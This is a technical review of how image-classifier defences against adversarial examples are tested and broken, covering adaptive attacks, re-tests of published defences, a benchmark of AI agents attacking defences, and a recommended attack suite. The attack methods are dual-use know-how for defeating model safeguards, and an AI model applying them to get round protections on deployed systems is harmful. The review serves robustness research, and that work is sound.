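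Xie and colleagues had considered an attack over many more random transformations and dismissed it as computationally impossible. Their strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8 percent. EOT reduced it to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on an image as successful only if the classifier mislabelled the image in all ten runs.

The encoding defence of Buckman and colleagues made adversarial training less effective. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into six ones followed by four zeros. Buckman and colleagues wrote their own attack for this encoding, trained the network against it and reported 80 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.031. BPDA, with a smooth ramp in place of each jump from zero to one, reduced this to 30 percent, compared with about 50 percent for adversarial training without the encoding. Training against a weak attack had left the network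 less able to resist a strong one. The original paper contained a warning sign, since adversarial images transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67 percent, well below the accuracy under the white-box attack.

By 2020, nearly all defence papers reported an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them, although most of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. The defenders had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

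Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, guessed why the original test might have failed, tried the simplest attack that followed from the guess, and revised it. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. A common fault in the original tests was a loss that could be high even when the attack failed. Suppose a defence classifies images and rejects suspicious ones. An attacker might maximise the sum of two scores, one for a wrong label and one for escaping rejection, but the attack succeeds only if both are positive. An image with scores of 10 and −1 has a higher sum than one with scores of 2 and 2, so even a perfect optimiser would choose the first image, which the defence rejects, and miss a successful attack.

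Neither study measures how often defences fail in general. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, but they chose them before knowing the results and reported every result. In all but one case, the defence's developers acknowledged that the attacks worked.

### Nine defences that optimise at test time

In 2022, Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation or another iterative calculation for every image they classify. One of the nine was the anti-adversary defence, which added nothing to the network beneath it. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the other eight, with the time per prediction relative to the same network without the defence:

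| Defence | Time | Claimed | Re-measured | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Mao and colleagues | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Yoon and colleagues | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% |
| Qian and colleagues | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Chen, Li and Zhang | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0% |
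| Shi and colleagues | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% |

The budget was 8/255, except for the defence by Chen, Li and Zhang, where it was 2/255. The last column is the most useful for judging what a defence contributes. The defences in the first four rows were applied to networks that were already robust, and all four left them slightly weaker. In three cases the loss was one or two points (10 to 20 of the 1,000 test images), so the results are better evidence that the defences did not help than that they did harm.

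The other four networks had little or no robustness of their own. Only the defence by Yoon and colleagues raised its network's accuracy by more than six points, but accuracy was still below the 44 percent that an ordinary adversarially trained network keeps under AutoAttack.

On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Hwang and colleagues' defence raised accuracy at a budget of 12/255 from 10.5 to 29.1 percent, or to 25.0 percent under a longer attack. But Croce and colleagues report that standard adversarial training reaches more than 40 percent on the same task.

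Chen, Li and Zhang's defence adds corrections to the network's internal values and recalculates them for each image. They argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the gradients of this calculation were too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defence and measured 34.5 percent accuracy on images made by running a 20-step PGD attack on the undefended network. They then ran the same attack on the defended network, treating the corrections as constants on the backward pass. Even with this rough approximation, accuracy fell to 9.5 percent, and Auto-PGD lowered it to 5.6 percent.

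Shi and colleagues' defence cleans an image in several steps. Standard BPDA would use only the gradient at the final, cleaned image as the substitute gradient. Croce and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at the intermediate and final images, which pushed the whole sequence towards a wrong label.

### A purification defence that adds noise

Yoon and colleagues' defence adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a score network, which estimates how to make a noisy image look more natural. (These scores are not class scores.) The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel value, about eight times the attacker's budget. After ten cleaning steps, a standard classifier computes class probabilities. The defence does this ten times with new noise and averages the probabilities, so one prediction takes 200 passes through the score network.

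In Yoon and colleagues' own tests, the strongest attack was PGD with both BPDA and EOT, which left 69.7 percent accuracy. For the backward pass, they replaced the whole cleaning process with a function that returns its input unchanged. Croce and colleagues noticed that this was unnecessary, because every cleaning step is an ordinary pass through a network and a computer can calculate its real gradient.

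Ten steps of Auto-PGD with the real gradients, averaged over 200 random runs at each step, reduced accuracy to 33.7 percent. This attack changed the gradients, the number of runs and the algorithm together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. It does show that a paper can name the right tools and still have a weak attack. A longer search might find more adversarial examples, but it would take a lot of computation, since even ten steps need 2,000 gradients per image.

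### When AutoAttack passes on unaltered images

Kang and colleagues' defence adds a neural ODE layer, which uses the network's internal features as the starting point for a differential equation and solves it numerically. They designed the equation so that nearby starting points settle at the same stable point, which should cancel small changes to the image. They added this layer to a network trained with TRADES, then tested the defended network both with AutoAttack directly and with images made by running AutoAttack on the TRADES network alone. Robust accuracy appeared to rise from 53.7 to 57.8 percent.

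The transfer test was much weaker than it looked because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image when it fails to fool the network or when the network already mislabels the image. AutoAttack fails on about 54 percent of the images on the TRADES network. If the network's clean accuracy is about 85 percent, like that of the TRADES network in an earlier section, it mislabels another 15 percent before any attack. Roughly two thirds of the supposedly adversarial images would then be unaltered.

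An attack that fails on one network can still produce an image that is useful against another. Suppose it lowers the true class's lead from 5 to 0.1. The first network still classifies the image correctly, but the added layer might cause an error. AutoAttack discards such an image. It also does not try to increase the network's confidence in a wrong label once it has found one, so even its successful images may not fool the other network.

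Croce and colleagues repeated the transfer with Auto-PGD, this time keeping the image with the highest loss whether or not it had fooled the TRADES network. On 1,000 images, they obtained these robust accuracies:

| Norm and budget | TRADES network alone | With the layer, AutoAttack images | With the layer, Auto-PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

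The discarded images account for most of the difference between the last two columns, and without that difference the defence has no advantage. The same pattern appeared in a larger version, for which Kang and colleagues had claimed 71.3 percent. Its accuracy fell to 64.2 percent when Croce and colleagues combined both sets of results, below the 66.6 percent of the network alone. The same default had also inflated the AutoAttack figures for the defences from Wu and colleagues and from Mao and colleagues, by about three points each.

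### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), seemed to have better evidence than most. It scored well under AutoAttack, and its gradients looked meaningful. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient towards a chosen label, the image came to resemble that class. Many robust networks have this property, and gradients that can produce a recognisable object seem useful to an attack.

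The defence makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise to them and feeds them together into one network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each produce a set of logits, and a function called CrossMax combines them. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest value any layer gave that class. Finally, it outputs the k-th highest of the resulting values for each class, with k = 3 in the released code.

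A case with three layers, two classes and k = 2 shows what this does to gradients:

| | Cat, logit | Dog, logit | Cat, after subtraction | Dog, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Output | | | 0 | −2 |

The output for "dog" is the middle value, −2, which comes from layer 1. If an attacker raises layer 2's logit for "dog" from 1 to 1.5, the output stays the same, so the gradient with respect to that logit is zero. Further small changes to the image may suddenly make another layer's logit the middle value. If the defence averaged the logits instead, every layer would contribute to the gradient at every step.

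In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original test could be trusted. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image had a known adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack, which found one for only 60 percent of the images. They also plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes. Keeping the random numbers fixed removed most of the spikes, and averaging over many random draws smoothed the loss surface on a larger scale.

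They then replaced CrossMax with a simple average, and PGD reliably broke the altered model. This could mean either that CrossMax had been hiding gradients or that it had been the real source of robustness. To find out which, they tested the adversarial images from the averaging model on the full defence. Many of the images fooled it too, so the full defence had adversarial examples that the original attack had missed.

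The next table gives accuracy at a budget of 8/255, with each line from "Transfer" to "More steps" adding to the PGD attack above it:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from the averaging model | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and EOT runs, margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
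| Combined with a separate Auto-PGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues tested only 100 images, so the final figures are uncertain by about six points either way, which is small compared with the 51-point fall on CIFAR-10. The result is also more convincing because two teams evaluated the defence separately before combining their work. The second team's Auto-PGD attack, which starts with three times the permitted budget and shrinks it during the run, left accuracy at 13.8 and 15.9 percent.

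The first version of this re-test reported accuracy close to zero, but its attack had a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change to the image therefore reached about 16/255 after two rounds and could grow to 160/255 after 20. Fort (2025) found the mistake when he could not reproduce the results, and he describes it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug. The figures in the table come from their corrected version, for which they saved the PGD images and checked them with a separate program.

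Fort also reported more than 20 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence that combines all 54 layers of its network. He called this figure preliminary, and it is another upper bound because it comes from his own attack. Zhang and colleagues had to train their models with the publicly released code because the larger and adversarially trained versions were not available, so their results do not establish how robust those versions are. Both sides agree that the defence keeps some robustness, though far less on CIFAR-100 than the original 48 percent.

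Fort also questions what should count as a failure. He showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images with a short list of possible labels. The audience mostly chose the same wrong labels as the model, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. If a change of 8/255 alters what people see, it seems unfair to call the model's answer an error. However, two images and a limited choice of labels are weak evidence that it does, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their adversarial changes had a recognisable meaning.

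### Can AI agents do the work?

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI agents built on language models could break published defences without help. The preprint (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeds if it reduces a defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

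| Agent | Research code | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

No agent could reach 100 percent on the research code, because some of those defences are too robust for the success criterion. TRADES, for example, keeps well over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so an expert would also fail by that criterion. The results could also overstate the agents' ability, because a language model might have learned from published attacks on some of the defences. However, giving agents the attack papers did not improve their results much.

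In the preprint, no agent broke the purification defence by Yoon and colleagues or Ensemble Everything Everywhere, although human testers reduced both to less than half of their clean accuracy. These results date from 2025, and newer models probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, but those attacks targeted language models.

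Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. An agent's success rate of 37 percent on research code shows that this claim was too strong, but an agent's failure to break a defence is still poor evidence that the defence is robust.

### The price of a stronger test

Adaptive attacks have exposed errors that fixed suites missed. But like any other failed search, a failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that a defence is robust. Hwang et al. and Mao et al. both wrote adaptive attacks that did worse than their non-adaptive ones. Both groups should have treated this as a sign of a problem, just as researchers should when a black-box attack beats a white-box one.

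Limited computing power also restricts what testers can check. Mao and colleagues' defence processes 512 images together and needs several graphics processors, so Croce and colleagues reduced the batch to 50 so that the defence would run on one. They acknowledge that this may have weakened the defence.

Standardising attacks would reduce the work, but the most effective attack differed between test-time defences. A checklist of the signs of gradient masking can't replace attacks designed for each defence either. Many researchers have treated the five signs as a sufficient test for randomised defences, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case.

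The results are also hard to compare. Yoon and colleagues' 33.7 percent and Hwang and colleagues' 43.8 percent come from different attacks, so the gap may partly reflect how well each attack suited its target.

According to the AutoAdvExBench preprint, researchers do not usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution in itself, so published studies tend to cover eight or more. A new defence may therefore go years without an independent adaptive attack, and until then its robustness figure depends on how thoroughly its designers tested it.

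## What a credible attack suite should include

Suppose a paper proposes a new deterministic CIFAR-10 defence, tests it on 1,000 images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and reports these results:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88% |
| PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy | 62% |
| DeepFool, share of images with a distance above 8/255 | 71% |
| RayS, 10,000 queries | 57% |

The network labels 880 of 1,000 images correctly. PGD found adversarial examples for 260 of them, DeepFool for 170 and RayS for 310. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 57 percent, and reporting PGD's 62 percent in the abstract would contradict the paper's own table. PGD missed at least 50 images that RayS broke, even though RayS uses only the predicted labels. DeepFool adds little at this budget, but its distances give a rough first robustness curve.

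The table should also have included the number of images that survived all three attacks, because readers can't work it out from the other numbers. The share that survived could be anywhere from 14 percent, if no two attacks broke the same image, to 57 percent, if the 310 images that RayS broke include every image that PGD or DeepFool broke.

The table also lacks a second loss function, random restarts, a check that PGD had converged, a score-based attack and an adaptive attack. A recent defence paper shows that running the same PGD for more steps would not make up for these omissions.

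### Why convergence is not enough

Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, propose a form of adversarial training that reuses adversarial examples from the previous pass through the training data. They tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, alongside older methods on the same architecture:

| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy, 5 restarts | PGD, margin loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
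| Adversarial training | 48.17% | 48.36% | 45.83% |
| TRADES | 51.72% | 49.90% | 48.84% |
| MART | 52.71% | 48.84% | 47.22% |
| MemLoss with TRADES | 52.97% | 50.89% | 49.79% |

MART looks a point better than TRADES under cross-entropy but a point worse under the margin loss, and AutoAttack confirms the second ranking. Testing with cross-entropy alone would therefore have ranked the two methods wrongly.

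To check for gradient masking, Mahdi and colleagues gave PGD more computation. Raising the number of steps from 40 to 1,000 lowered accuracy only from 52.23 to 52.10 percent, and raising the number of restarts from one to 20 lowered it to 51.82 percent. They concluded that the attack was close to the strongest it could be. This was probably true for PGD with cross-entropy, but on their main network AutoAttack lowered accuracy 3.2 points further than PGD with five restarts did. They ran the convergence check on a network with a shorter training run, so its figures are not exactly comparable. Even when more computation no longer improves one attack, a different attack may still lower accuracy further.

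### The suite, in order

These settings suit a claim about CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Settings | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 iterations, 5 restarts | all 10,000 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 100 iterations for each of 9 wrong classes | all 10,000 |
| FAB, targeted | 100 iterations for each of 9 wrong classes | all 10,000 |
| Square | 5,000 queries | all 10,000 |
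| RayS | 10,000 queries, or 40,000 if other results look odd | 1,000 |
| Transfer from the undefended network | Auto-PGD, 100 iterations with each of 3 losses | at least 1,000 |
| Adaptive attack | written for the defence | at least 1,000 |

The first four attacks make up AutoAttack, with four extra restarts for cross-entropy. Using them unchanged lets readers compare the result with published figures.

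**Auto-PGD with two losses** comes first because it is fast and breaks most of the images that any attack will break. Cross-entropy is useful against random defences, because it keeps lowering the network's confidence in the true class after the label has changed. The targeted DLR loss copes with large logits and tries the wrong classes one at a time. For a target class t it is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2),

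where z_(1), z_(3) and z_(4) are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The untargeted version divides by z_(1) − z_(3). That would fail for a target in third place, because the numerator and the denominator would be equal and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attacker did. With logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a true class in first place and a target in third, the formula above gives −4/4.5, or about −0.89, and the attack has a slope to follow. The formula needs at least four classes. With two or three, the margin loss can take its place.

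**A minimum-distance attack** gives the robustness curve, and FAB does this for ℓ∞. For an ℓ2 claim, DDN or SuperDeepFool finds smaller perturbations than DeepFool with modest computation.

**Square** can expose gradients that mislead the first three attacks. If it fools the model on images where they failed, the tester should run it again with 10,000 queries and several restarts, as Croce and Hein did for k-winners-take-all.

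**RayS** covers the case where class scores also mislead the attacker. It is the slowest attack in the suite, so the tester should run it only on images that survived the gradient attacks and Square. If 450 of 1,000 images survive, a limit of 40,000 queries per image means at most 18 million queries instead of 40 million. If RayS breaks none of the 450, the tester can be 95 percent confident that it would break fewer than about 0.7 percent of such survivors in the whole dataset, so a small sample is enough for this check.

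**Transfer attacks** matter most when the defence adds something to an existing network. For the neural ODE defence, Croce and colleagues transferred high-loss images made with the cross-entropy loss, the margin loss and the targeted DLR loss with three target classes. They counted an image as broken if any of its transferred versions fooled the defended network.

Adversarial images built against a faster version of a defence can be more effective than images built against the undefended network. The defence by Wu and colleagues takes 20 optimisation steps per image, and Croce and colleagues attacked it with images built against a version that takes only five. The full defence was 65.9 percent accurate on images built against the undefended network, but 61.1 percent accurate on those built against the five-step version. The undefended network itself was 63.0 percent accurate under attack,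 so a tester who used only the images built against it would have reported a gain of about three points that did not exist.

**The adaptive attack** must run on the full defence, from the input image to the final label. Transferring adversarial images made against the undefended network cannot replace it. Such images left the defence by Hwang and colleagues with 56.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62.0 percent on the house numbers of SVHN. When Croce and colleagues attacked the full defence directly, accuracy fell to 43.8 and 29.1 percent.

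Nobody can fix the settings of an adaptive attack in advance, but a few practices carry over from one defence to another. The tester should use real gradients wherever the software can compute them, and BPDA only where it can't. For a randomised defence, 20 gradient samples per step is a reasonable start, and the tester can double the number until accuracy stops falling. Croce and colleagues used four samples for one defence, 16 for another and 200 for the very noisy one by Yoon and colleagues.

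### When to drop DeepFool or RayS

A tester who runs FAB or a similar attack can drop DeepFool. It is still useful only during development, when a defender wants a rough distance for every image within a minute. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that DeepFool could still be useful with care, but that running a slower gradient attack for many iterations was simpler and less error-prone. If a paper claims robustness at only one budget, the tester doesn't need FAB for the curve either, since Auto-PGD at five or six budgets gives enough points to draw it.

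Dropping RayS is riskier, but it is reasonable if the network is deterministic, has ordinary logits and no zero gradients, and Square succeeds on almost no inputs where Auto-PGD failed. Most networks with plain adversarial training meet these conditions. RayS should stay if the defence rounds, hides or inflates its scores, or changes the input before classifying it.

Some claims need a different replacement:

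- For an ℓ2 claim, a label-only attack built for ℓ2, such as HSJA or the Boundary Attack, should replace RayS.
- For a random defence, both DeepFool and RayS give unreliable distances, and Auto-PGD with averaged gradients should replace them.
- For a very slow defence, RayS may be unaffordable. At the speed that Wu and colleagues gave for an ordinary network, 1,000 images take two to three hours. On a defence that takes 176 times as long per prediction, the same run would take at least two weeks.

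### The guidelines of 2019 and 2022

Most of these choices follow two sets of published advice. Carlini and colleagues sorted theirs by severity. The flaws that can invalidate a whole evaluation include a vague threat model, the lack of an adaptive attack, missing clean accuracy and unreleased code. Less general items follow, such as testing transfer, averaging over randomness and trying random noise. In their 2022 study, Croce and colleagues added advice for defences that run an optimisation at test time:

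| Subject | 2019 advice | 2022 addition |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | use a source network as similar as possible, and aim for confident errors | also try public robust networks, and keep high-loss images that failed |
| Black-box attacks | run at least one without gradients and one with labels only | run Square and RayS, and check that the defence beats the network beneath it |
| White-box attacks | start from the strongest attack for the norm, then tune it | run Auto-PGD with several losses and restarts on the full defence |
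| Steps without gradients | use BPDA | try several substitutes, including gradients from intermediate steps |
| Randomness | average over draws, and check that the attack works with randomness fixed | average, or fix the random seed at each attack step |
| Adaptive attack | always include one | it should do better than the non-adaptive attacks |

The comparison with the underlying network is the most valuable addition. Evaluators can make it without knowing how the defence works, and it would have exposed the anti-adversary defence immediately.

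Fixing the seed is useful for finding out whether an attack works at all, but the reported accuracy should come from fresh random numbers. When Croce and colleagues fixed the seed for the defence by Mao and colleagues, accuracy was 56.4 percent, compared with 58.4 percent when the random numbers changed. An attacker would have to predict the random numbers to count on the lower figure.

Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to treat their list as a pass mark. They thought that completely ineffective defences could satisfy every item, and they noted that some of the strongest defences, including that of Mądry and colleagues, did not satisfy them all. They also expected the common flaws to change, and some have. Nearly every defence paper now includes an adaptive attack, so it is more useful to check how good that attack is than whether the paper has one.

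More recent work keeps the same aims but changes the settings. Doldo and colleagues' 2025 cycle detection method reduces the computation needed for long PGD runs, and AttackBench gives testers a reason to check which library their Auto-PGD comes from. The 2025 ballot study by Mahmood and colleagues extends the checks for zero gradients to undefended networks.

### Do similar attacks add anything?

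Carlini and colleagues say that applying many nearly identical attacks is not useful. They give the example of PGD, which differs from the older iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues mainly in its random start. They prefer a short table of diverse attacks, each adapted to the defence, to a huge table of standard ones.

Croce and Hein also argue for diversity, yet two of their four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD. They differ mainly in their loss and targets, which can be enough for one to succeed where the other fails. Other researchers run nine or more attacks, and AutoAE found a few extra adversarial examples by recombining familiar attacks.

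How similar two attacks are depends on what makes them fail. Two attacks that use the same loss, for example, both fail when that loss has no gradient, even if their step sizes are very different. In the tests by Mahdi and colleagues, using 25 times as many steps gained 0.13 points and using 20 times as many restarts gained 0.41, while switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss gained about two points. A tester with spare computing time should try a new loss, a new source network or a new kind of access before adding another variant of PGD.

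Adding an attack can only lower the upper bound on a deterministic network's robust accuracy, which is the argument for a long list. With a random defence, each added attack also gets another chance to succeed by luck. Suppose the network mislabels an image in one prediction out of 20, whatever the attacker does. If ten attacks each get one try, the chance that at least one appears to succeed is 40 percent. Croce and Hein avoided most of this problem. For each image, they chose the altered version that the network mislabelled most often in five runs, then measured accuracy on the chosen versions.

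Researchers can show which attacks contributed to the test of their defence by reporting how many images each one broke that no other attack did. An attack with a count of zero added nothing on that network, but it may be the only one that works on another.

### Checking the attacks

The tester should run Auto-PGD separately at budgets such as 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 and plot accuracy against budget. Accuracy should never rise as the budget grows. Starting each run from the previous budget's adversarial examples would guarantee this, but it would also hide a fault that separate runs could reveal.

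The curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget must fall to zero as the budget grows. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same plain grey. The network gives that grey image a single label, which is right for only one of the ten classes, so robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 10 percent. A budget of 1 lets the attacker change any image into any other, so accuracy must be zero unless the network gives every image the same label. An attack that leaves accuracy at 3 percent with this budget has failed on those images.

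ℓ2 distances have a similar limit. On MNIST, the median distance between a digit and the nearest image with another label is less than 9. Carlini and colleagues point out that any claim of a larger median distance to the nearest adversarial example therefore can't be true.

The suite should report accuracy against the number of attack iterations. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations and checking that the attack does not improve. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, they expect white-box attacks with steps of 1/255 to converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, although they cite a case that needed a million. Auto-PGD adjusts its step sizes to the total number of iterations, so the first 100 iterations of a 400-iteration run differ from a complete run of 100. The tester therefore needs separate runs of 100, 200 and 400 iterations.

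Averages can hide misses, so the tester should list the images that a black-box attack (Square or RayS) broke and the white-box gradient attacks did not. The list should be very short. A long list means that the gradient attacks are incomplete, but it doesn't prove that the defence is worthless. In Croce and Hein's results, Square beat every gradient attack on eight of nine MNIST networks, by 0.6 to 5.6 points. One of the eight, the network of Mądry and colleagues, still kept 88.5 percent accuracy under the whole suite.

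A tester can count the images whose first gradient is exactly zero with one backward pass per image. If there are many, the tester can divide the logits by 100 and count again. The number format also matters. Mahmood and colleagues trace part of the rounding in their ballot networks to TensorFloat-32, a lower-precision format that the PyTorch library uses for convolutions on NVIDIA chips. Testers can switch off this format, which keeps 10 bits of each number's fractional part, compared with 23 in the ordinary 32-bit format.

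**Controls.** An attack that can't break an undefended network has a bug. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on defences already known to be weak, or on a network deliberately made vulnerable. They also suggest removing only the parts of the defence that are supposed to provide robustness. If the network still looks robust, one of the remaining parts is probably obstructing the attack. The tester can also add random noise within the budget at least 10,000 times per image. Any success on an image that the gradient attacks failed to break points to a fault in those attacks.

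### What to report

A reader needs enough information to repeat the test and to attack the defence in a new way:

- the threat model, with the dataset, norm, budget, the attacker's goal and access, and whether the attacker knows the random numbers;
- clean accuracy and, for a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, how clean accuracy changes with the rejection threshold;
- the settings of each attack, with its library, version, loss, iterations, restarts, target classes and query limit;
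- the outcome of each attack on each image, with the adversarial images themselves;
- the code, with a single command that passes one image through the whole defence;
- the checkpoint, meaning the trained weights of the network that the authors tested;
- the computation, with the time per prediction relative to the undefended network, the number of passes per attack and the number format.

Code and checkpoints matter most for later testing. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one re-tested existing ones, so a defence without code may never get an independent test. Saved adversarial images let others check that each change stays within the budget. That check would have caught the bug in the first re-test of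 Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

Authors should also say how they chose the final network. Mahdi and colleagues kept the version that did best under a 20-step PGD attack on the test images. This probably makes their robust accuracy slightly too high, because they used the same images to choose the network and to measure it. Choosing the network on a separate validation set would avoid the problem.

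Comparisons with earlier defences should use the lowest accuracy anyone has found for them. If a paper claimed 99 percent accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80 percent, Carlini and colleagues say the original result is wrong and new papers should cite 80 percent.

### Sampling error

If a network's robust accuracy under an attack is p, and the tester draws n images at random, the 95 percent margin of error is about

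1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a robust accuracy of 50% measured on 1,000 images, the standard error is 0.0158 and the 95% margin of error is 3.1 percentage points either way. The margin is 1.0 point with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 9.8 points with 100 images. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

Comparing two defences on separate random samples is less precise than measuring the accuracy of one. With 1,000 images each and accuracies near 50 percent, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.4 points. Using the same images for both makes the comparison more precise, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose that, out of 1,000 shared images, only defence A withstands the attack on 60 and only defence B on 40. A is then 2 points better, with a margin of error of about 2 points, so the advantage is close to the limit of what chance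 could plausibly produce. Authors can do this calculation only if they have kept the result for each image.

Testing more images does not correct for a weak attack. Mahdi and colleagues had a sampling margin of 1 point on the full test set, but PGD overestimated their main network's accuracy by at least 3.2 points. A tester who can run only one should usually choose the full suite on 1,000 images over plain PGD on 10,000.

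The precision needed depends on the use. Mahmood and colleagues describe a two-candidate election in which 12 percent of ballots leave the race blank and one candidate leads by 2 points. An attacker who prints the ballots adds a faint pattern that makes an empty bubble count as a vote for the trailing candidate. If the pattern works on only 10 percent of ballots, and 30 percent of the voters whose ballots then show two votes submit them anyway, the trailing candidate wins by about half a point. A robust accuracy of 90 percent would therefore not protect this election, though it would be a remarkable result on CIFAR-10.

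### How a certificate closes the question

An attack suite has no natural stopping point, because somebody may always find a better attack. A certificate can provide one. For the MNIST network from the first section, whose designers had proofs for 93.32 percent of the test images, the results of Croce and Hein show how far each attack narrows the gap:

| Source of the upper bound | Robust accuracy | Images still undecided |
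|---|---|---|
| FAB, targeted | 96.84% | 352 |
| The designers' own test | 96.38% | 306 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 95.32% | 200 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 94.88% | 156 |
| Square | 93.97% | 65 |
| AutoAttack, all four attacks | 93.96% | 64 |

The network mislabels 162 of the 10,000 images without any attack, another 442 have a known adversarial example, and 9,332 are proven to have none. The remaining 64 are unresolved, so no future attack can lower robust accuracy on these 10,000 images by more than 0.64 points.

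The table also shows how much each part of the suite contributed on a network whose true robustness is known almost exactly. Square accounted for nearly all of the suite's success, and using gradient attacks alone would have left more than twice as many images undecided. The proofs are the only evidence that Square came so close to the limit.

The remaining 64 images are few enough for methods that would be too slow on the whole dataset. A tester could run a million queries or hours of exact verification on each one. Each new adversarial example would lower the upper bound by 0.01 points, and each new proof would raise the lower bound by the same amount.

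If the 10,000 test images are a random sample of handwritten digits, the margin of error at this accuracy is about 0.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap between the bounds. A tester would therefore learn little more about how the network handles new digits by using better attacks.

Few defences come this close. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on datasets such as CIFAR-10 at large budgets. A low certified lower bound is still worth reporting. If a CIFAR-10 network has proofs for 30 percent of images and keeps 50 percent accuracy under the full suite, the reader knows that a better attack could lower its accuracy by at most 20 points.
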